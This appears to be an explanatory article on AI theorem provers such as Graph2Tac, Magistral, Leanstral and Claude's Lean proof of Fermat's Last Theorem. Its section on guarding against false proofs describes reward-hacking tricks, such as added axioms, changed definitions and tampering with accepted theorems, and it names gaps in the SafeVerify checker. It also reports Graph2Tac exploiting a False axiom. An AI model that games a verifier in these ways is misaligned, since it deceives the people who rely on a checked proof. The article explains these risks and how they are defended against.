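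where xₙ and xₘ are the current vectors, e is a vector for the kind of edge, and Norm rescales the result. F and G are small networks that training adjusts.

The table has no vector for a definition outside the training data, so the program computes one. It sets the new definition's node to zero and runs the eight updates. It then combines that node's final vector with the average over all nodes, passes the result through another small network, and scales the output to length 1. If a package defines f and then uses f to define g, the program computes f's vector first and adds it to the table so it can use it when computing g's.

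The team trained the network to compute vectors that match the learned ones in the table. For a known definition with table vector u and computed vector v, the error is 1 − u·v, which is 0 when the two are equal. The training objective is 1,000 times this error plus the error in predicting human proof steps.

Suppose the goal is 2·x = f(x), and that T1 is an earlier theorem stating this for every x. The same network processes the goal's graph, averages its node vectors, and compares the result with a vector for each tactic to get a probability for each tactic with its arguments left blank, such as `apply _`. To fill the blank, another small network produces a query vector and compares it with every definition in the table and every hypothesis of the goal. The probability of `apply T1` is the probability of `apply _` times the probability of T1 given `apply _`. This works even if T1 is new,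 because the network computes T1's vector from its statement.

The model returns up to 256 suggestions for a goal. The search tries the most probable sequences of steps first by giving each step with probability P a length of −log P and looking for short paths.

### How well Graph2Tac worked

The team tested on whole packages that the model had not seen. They drew 2,000 theorems at random and gave each solver ten minutes per theorem on one processor. These results exclude two packages.

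| Solver | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Graph2Tac | 26.1% |
| Graph2Tac without the definition network | 17.4% |
| Nearest neighbor, using recent proofs | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbor, using only training proofs | 15.0% |
| Graph2Tac and recent-proof nearest neighbor, half the time each | 33.2% |
| CoqHammer, which passes goals to other automatic provers | 17.4% |
| Text transformer, with a graphics processor | 14.8% |

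Computing vectors for new definitions thus raised the score by half. The baseline is rather weak, though, because it gives each new definition a random vector. Blaauwbroek and colleagues acknowledge other options, such as a vector based on the definition's name.

The nearest-neighbor solver does almost as well as Graph2Tac and needs no training. It stores the last 1,000 proof steps, finds the goals most like the current one, and repeats the tactics that people used there. It compares goals by hand-made features, a method Rute had expected to do worse. Much of its success comes from copying nearby proofs in the same file. In one case, the test theorem was the third in a row with the same one-line proof. Graph2Tac did better only at longer time limits. The combined score shows that each solver also proves many theorems the other doesn't, because the nearest-neighbor solver learns from new proofs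 and Graph2Tac learns from new definitions.

One of the excluded packages, tlc, contains an axiom called `skip_axiom` that asserts False. The package's developers use it as a placeholder for missing proofs. Anything follows from False, and Graph2Tac used the axiom to prove 192 of 500 test theorems in that package. These proofs are valid in Coq given the axiom, but they aren't evidence of mathematical skill.

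The team trained only one copy of each model, and training was unstable. A different choice of test packages would probably change the scores. Graph2Tac can't use tactics that a new package introduces, and it can't write a new formula as an argument. Most other Coq provers would not run in the same test system, so the comparison with them is informal.

### Text or graphs

PACT's model writes tactics as text, so it can produce any tactic, including one that contains a new formula, but it has to guess the name of a lemma that wasn't in its training data. Graph2Tac chooses from a list of existing items, so it can use a new lemma but can't build a formula. One test theorem needed the expression y ⊔ z in the middle of its proof, and the text transformer was the only learned solver that could write it.

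PACT's 48.4 percent and Graph2Tac's 26.1 percent don't show which approach is better, because they come from different proof assistants, libraries and kinds of split. The Coq test did include a text transformer, but it was small and had trained only on Coq proofs. The team avoided general text partly because it might contain the test proofs, and partly because they wanted models that an ordinary Coq user could run. But general text helped PACT a great deal. One version's score fell from 46.0 to 40.4 percent when Han and colleagues left out WebMath.

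In January 2022, when he was already at IBM, Rute wrote that text is not always the most refined way to give data to a network but is "one of the most flexible". He also considered transformers among the most powerful networks available.

The field has since adopted text-based models. The March 2025 revision of *Lean Copilot* (2024) describes neural theorem proving as the combination of large language models with proof assistants. The abstract of the April 2025 talk *Formal Reasoning Meets LLMs* links much of the recent progress in AI for mathematics to training language models on mathematical text. In May 2025, Fleureau presented KiminaProver as the state of the art in *Project Numina and AI for Theorem Proving*, part of a lecture series on large language models. Leanstral, Mistral AI's Lean prover, is also text-based.

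Text models still need some way to handle new definitions. One option is to look up the relevant definitions and add them to the model's input. Blaauwbroek and colleagues mentioned this in 2024 but doubted that it would scale to a full hierarchy, in which each definition depends on many others.

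## Reasoning models and Lean agents at Mistral AI

Rute moved from IBM to Mistral AI in the first half of 2025. His slides for a January talk to Lean users still listed IBM as his employer. By June he was one of 19 core contributors to Magistral, Mistral AI's first reasoning model (a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers).

That autumn the company set up a team for formal mathematics. On 29 September, Albert Jiang (2025) listed its members in *AI for formal math researcher at Mistral AI* as Rute, Simon Sorg, Maxime Darrin and himself, with support from Guillaume Lample. They wanted a single model that could act as prover, proof agent and autoformalizer. An autoformalizer translates ordinary mathematical text into the language of a proof assistant. Mistral AI also advertised the jobs on the forum for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Rute evidently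 wrote that version, since it is in the first person and names the other three members.

Jiang's notice is the latest dated record of Rute's place in the team. Jiang is now Head of Formal Reasoning, according to the speaker profile *Albert Qiaochu Jiang*. On Bluesky, Rute describes himself simply as an AI researcher.

### Rute's views on AI and mathematics

Rute's January talk, *The Last Mile*, was about the gap between AI's test scores and its everyday use. He noted that AI could prove 48 percent or more of the theorems in the libraries of several proof assistants, and asked why their users still had no AI help beyond "hammers" such as CoqHammer. He included himself among "the worst offenders". The same month, he wrote about a mathematician who had got a major insight from ChatGPT but was reluctant to admit it in a paper, which Rute found sad.

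Rute had made two proposals on Bluesky a few weeks earlier. On 21 December 2024, Rute suggested that benchmarks should "severely punish" wrong answers and give blank ones zero, because AI is most useful when people know that an answer is correct. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. A model that is right with probability p gains an average of p − 9(1 − p) points by answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.9. If wrong answers lose no points, guessing is always worthwhile.

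Two days later he wrote that autoformalization was the most important need if automatic provers were to solve open problems. He thought general-purpose models such as OpenAI's o3 could already do the reasoning, but people needed to verify the results "with absolute certainty". He also thought checking should happen while a model reasons, not only at the end.

That certainty extends only to the formal statement. In July 2025, Rute asked teams attempting the International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean whether they would use automatic translations of the problems, manual ones, or the public IMOLean collection. The choice matters because a mistranslated problem can be much easier than the original.

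### Training Magistral on answers a program can check

Large-scale reinforcement learning needs a reward that a program can compute. In *Magistral*, Rastogi, Jiang, Lo and colleagues (2025) therefore used mathematical problems with a definite final answer and programming problems with tests. On a mathematical problem, the model must put its final answer in a marked box. A response in the wrong format scores 0. A response in the right format scores 0.1, plus another 0.9 if its answer matches the known one. The checking program accepts equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Very long responses receive a small penalty, and responses that stay in the user's language receive a small bonus.

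The training algorithm is a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers each problem several times and the program compares the rewards. Suppose that all eight responses to a problem have the right format and two are correct. Ignoring the penalty and the bonus, the correct responses each get a reward of 1 and the other six each get 0.1, for an average of 0.325. The two correct responses are 0.675 above the average, so training makes them more likely. The others are 0.225 below it and become less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and no response is above or below the average, so the team dropped such groups.

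The problems therefore had to be hard for the model but not impossible. The team started with 699,000 and kept 501,000 whose answers a program could check. An older Mistral model tried each problem 16 times, and the team removed those it never solved or solved too often. Because a weak model fails on many good problems, they then trained a first reasoning model on the remaining problems and used it to filter the whole collection again. They also removed problems where most of this model's answers agreed with each other but not with the official answer, which was then probably wrong. This left 38,000 problems.

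Mistral trained the larger model, Magistral Medium, without any examples from other reasoning models. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 26.8 to 73.6 percent. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, also trained with reinforcement learning alone, had scored 71.0 percent. When the team trained a smaller model only on mathematics, its score on a programming test also rose, from 22.7 to 38.3 percent.

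The team also tried giving partial credit to programs that passed some of their tests. Training went faster because fewer groups had identical rewards, but the final score on a programming benchmark was 2 percent lower. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that partial credit encourages wrong solutions.

Magistral's reward does not depend on the reasoning, so a faulty argument that happens to end in the right number earns full marks. A wrong guess in the box earns 0.1 and an empty response earns 0, so the reward favors guessing, which Rute had wanted benchmarks to penalize. The team also had to leave out problems that ask for a proof, because their program, unlike Lean, could not grade proofs.

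### Leanstral

Leanstral is Mistral AI's model for writing Lean. According to *Leanstral* (2026), Mistral AI released the first version on 16 March 2026 and retired it on 30 June. Leanstral 1.5 followed on 2 July. It has 119 billion parameters but uses only about 6.5 billion for any one token, so it takes little compute to run. According to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, the network contains 128 "experts", or smaller networks, and four of them process each token.

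Mistral AI credits the July announcement to the "Leanstral Team" and names no individuals. In March, the company promised a technical report, which would normally list its authors, but the July announcement does not mention one. Rute had joined the formal mathematics team by September 2025, so he may well have worked on Leanstral, but there is no record of what he did on it.

Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes three stages of training. Mid-training continues the model's general training on selected material, fine-tuning then uses worked examples, and the last stage is reinforcement learning in two environments with CISPO, a relative of GRPO.

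In the first environment, the model receives a theorem statement and must prove or disprove it. It submits a proof, gets Lean's error messages, and tries again until the proof works or the token budget runs out. If `rfl` fails on 0 + n = n, for example, the model can try induction next. The option to disprove probably helps with automatically translated statements, some of which are false.

In the second environment, the model works more like a programmer. It can edit a folder of Lean files, run commands, and get the current goals and errors from Lean. The tasks include finishing incomplete proofs in a large project and writing the lemmas those proofs need. If a task takes more than the 256,000 tokens the model can handle at once, "compaction" shortens the record of earlier work so that the model can continue.

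### The guard against false proofs

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns the reward, including tricks that get a false proof accepted. Lean's kernel is hard to exploit, but a submitted file can add an axiom, change a definition or use Lean's programming features to tamper with the list of accepted theorems.

Mistral AI therefore checks the final result in the second environment with its own version of *SafeVerify*, a program that compares two compiled files. The target file contains the theorems, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of each proof, and the other file is the model's submission. The check has several steps:

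1. It runs the contents of both files through the kernel again, which exposes tampering.
2. It looks for each target theorem in the submission, with the same name and the same statement.
3. It compares the definitions, which must be identical unless the target left them unfinished.
4. It rejects any proof that uses an axiom other than Lean's three standard ones.

The last step would catch proofs like those that Graph2Tac built on `skip_axiom` in Coq. The third step has a gap. If a finished definition g uses an unfinished definition f, the program counts g as unfinished too, and the submission may rewrite it. The program also doesn't recheck imported files.

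### What a larger token budget buys

PutnamBench contains 672 problems from the Putnam, a competition for university students. Mistral AI gave Leanstral 1.5 eight attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is fair for formal proofs because Lean can identify a successful attempt without a human judge.

| Token limit per attempt | Problems solved | Share of 672 |
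|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 | 6.5% |
| 200,000 | 244 | 36.3% |
| 1 million | 493 | 73.4% |
| 4 million | 587 | 87.4% |

Each doubling of the token limit up to 1 million added a little over 100 solved problems on average. Raising the limit from 1 million to 4 million added only 47 per doubling, but the 94 problems this added were more than half of the 179 still unsolved. Each of those successes took a lot of compute, since the higher limit allows up to 24 million more tokens per problem over the eight attempts.

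Mistral AI puts the cost at about $4 per problem. Seed-Prover 1.5, another developer's system, solved seven fewer problems at its high setting, at a cost Mistral AI estimates at $300 or more per problem. Some provers ranked higher, but they either had help from proofs in ordinary language or cost much more.

Leanstral 1.5 also solved every problem in miniF2F, a collection that ranges from elementary exercises to olympiad problems. It solved 87 percent of a set of graduate-level abstract algebra problems and 34 percent of a doctoral-level set.

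### Work in real projects

FLTEval is closer to what Rute asked for in *The Last Mile*. Its tasks come from real changes to Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The model has to complete all the proofs in a change and define any new concepts correctly.

| Model | Attempts | FLTEval score |
|---|---|---|
| First Leanstral | 1 | 21.9 |
| First Leanstral | 16 | 31.9 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 1 | 28.9 |
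| Leanstral 1.5 | 8 | 43.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apparently 1 | 39.6 |

Leanstral 1.5 beat Opus at one-seventh of the cost, but it needed several attempts. With one attempt each, Opus was well ahead. Multiple attempts are also harder to justify here than on PutnamBench, because Lean can reject a broken proof but can't check whether a new definition is the right one. The two announcements give slightly different scores for the first Leanstral. In July, Mistral AI reported 31.9 with eight attempts, but the March table lists 31.0 for eight and 31.9 for sixteen.

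The March announcement also describes a small, routine maintenance task. A user's script had stopped working in a new version of Lean because a rewrite no longer matched a type under its new name. Leanstral, which had not trained on that version, reproduced the failure and found that changing the keyword `def` to `abbrev` would let Lean treat the name as the type it stands for.

Mistral AI also used Leanstral 1.5 to prove properties of software. In one long test, the model proved that adding or deleting an item in an AVL tree, a search tree that rebalances itself, takes time at most proportional to the logarithm of the tree's size. The proof took 2.7 million tokens and 22 compactions.

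Mistral searched for bugs in 57 repositories of Rust code. A tool called Aeneas translated the code into Lean, and Leanstral guessed from the code what each part should do and stated this as properties to prove. It had four attempts to prove each property and, if all four failed, four more to prove its negation.

The search flagged 47 violated properties. Of these, 11 pointed to real bugs, 5 of them new. The other 36 were false alarms even though Lean had checked the proofs, probably because Leanstral had often guessed wrong about what the programmer wanted. Mistral AI does not say how many bugs the search missed.

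One of the bugs was in code that turns unsigned whole numbers back into signed ones. In this "zigzag" encoding, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for 0, −1, 1, −2 and 2. To decode an odd number, the program adds 1, halves the result and changes the sign. The largest unsigned 64-bit number is odd, and adding 1 to it gives a number that doesn't fit in 64 bits. The program then crashes in debug mode and silently corrupts the value in release mode. Tests on ordinary inputs could easily miss this, but a proof has to cover every input.

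### After the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, two months after the release of Leanstral 1.5, dozens of Claude agents finished the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem behind FLTEval. They wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as mathlib. The agents produced about six billion tokens, nearly 190 times the most that Leanstral could use on one Putnam problem.

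The agents followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's proof, and a researcher occasionally told them what to do next. At first they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that maps the dependencies between theorems and lets agents search for results that others have already proved. Lean checked the final proof, and a separate program confirmed that its statement matched the one in mathlib.

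In *FLT* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, Buzzard notes that Fermat's Last Theorem was the last one on Freek Wiedijk's 20-year-old list of 100 challenges for proof assistants. Buzzard's project follows a more modern proof, so Claude's work does not simply replace it. Buzzard also told Anthropic that automatically formalized proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon".

This is strong evidence that autoformalization works on a large scale, but it doesn't fully test Rute's December 2024 claim, which was about unsolved problems, because Wiles had published his proof in 1995. Claude's own new results are a better test. Checking a new result by hand can take months or years, and Anthropic reports that many of Claude's recent ones were formalized in Lean in parallel with the proof.

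These results support Rute's view that formal checking would be valuable and that general-purpose models could do the reasoning. It's less clear that autoformalization was the most important thing missing in 2024, since the models also had to become much better at mathematics than o3. The Claude model that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem was a general-purpose one, and its skill in Lean seems to have come largely with its general ability.

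There is less evidence for Rute's other claim, that models should check their work as they go. According to Anthropic, Claude appears to use the unfinished Lean pieces of a new proof to test its ideas, much as it uses numerical simulations. Leanstral's training also depends on constant feedback from Lean. But neither company compares its results with those of the same model without Lean. The PutnamBench scores can't show whether checking helps, because longer reasoning helps even when nothing checks the intermediate steps. Magistral's reward rose with the logarithm of its response length, even though it had no checker to use while reasoning.

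By late 2026, the hardest public tests in Lean went well beyond competition problems. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover ranked first on Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, with 264 problems solved. These include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved recently, and John Milnor's theorem that a seven-dimensional sphere can have more than one smooth structure. Leanstral's score of 587 on PutnamBench is little indication of how it would do on such problems.

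Leanstral's main advantages are its low cost and the fact that anyone can download it. Mistral AI planned to retire the hosted version on 30 September 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *Leanstral 1.5 at a glance*, but users can still run the model on their own machines if they have substantial hardware.
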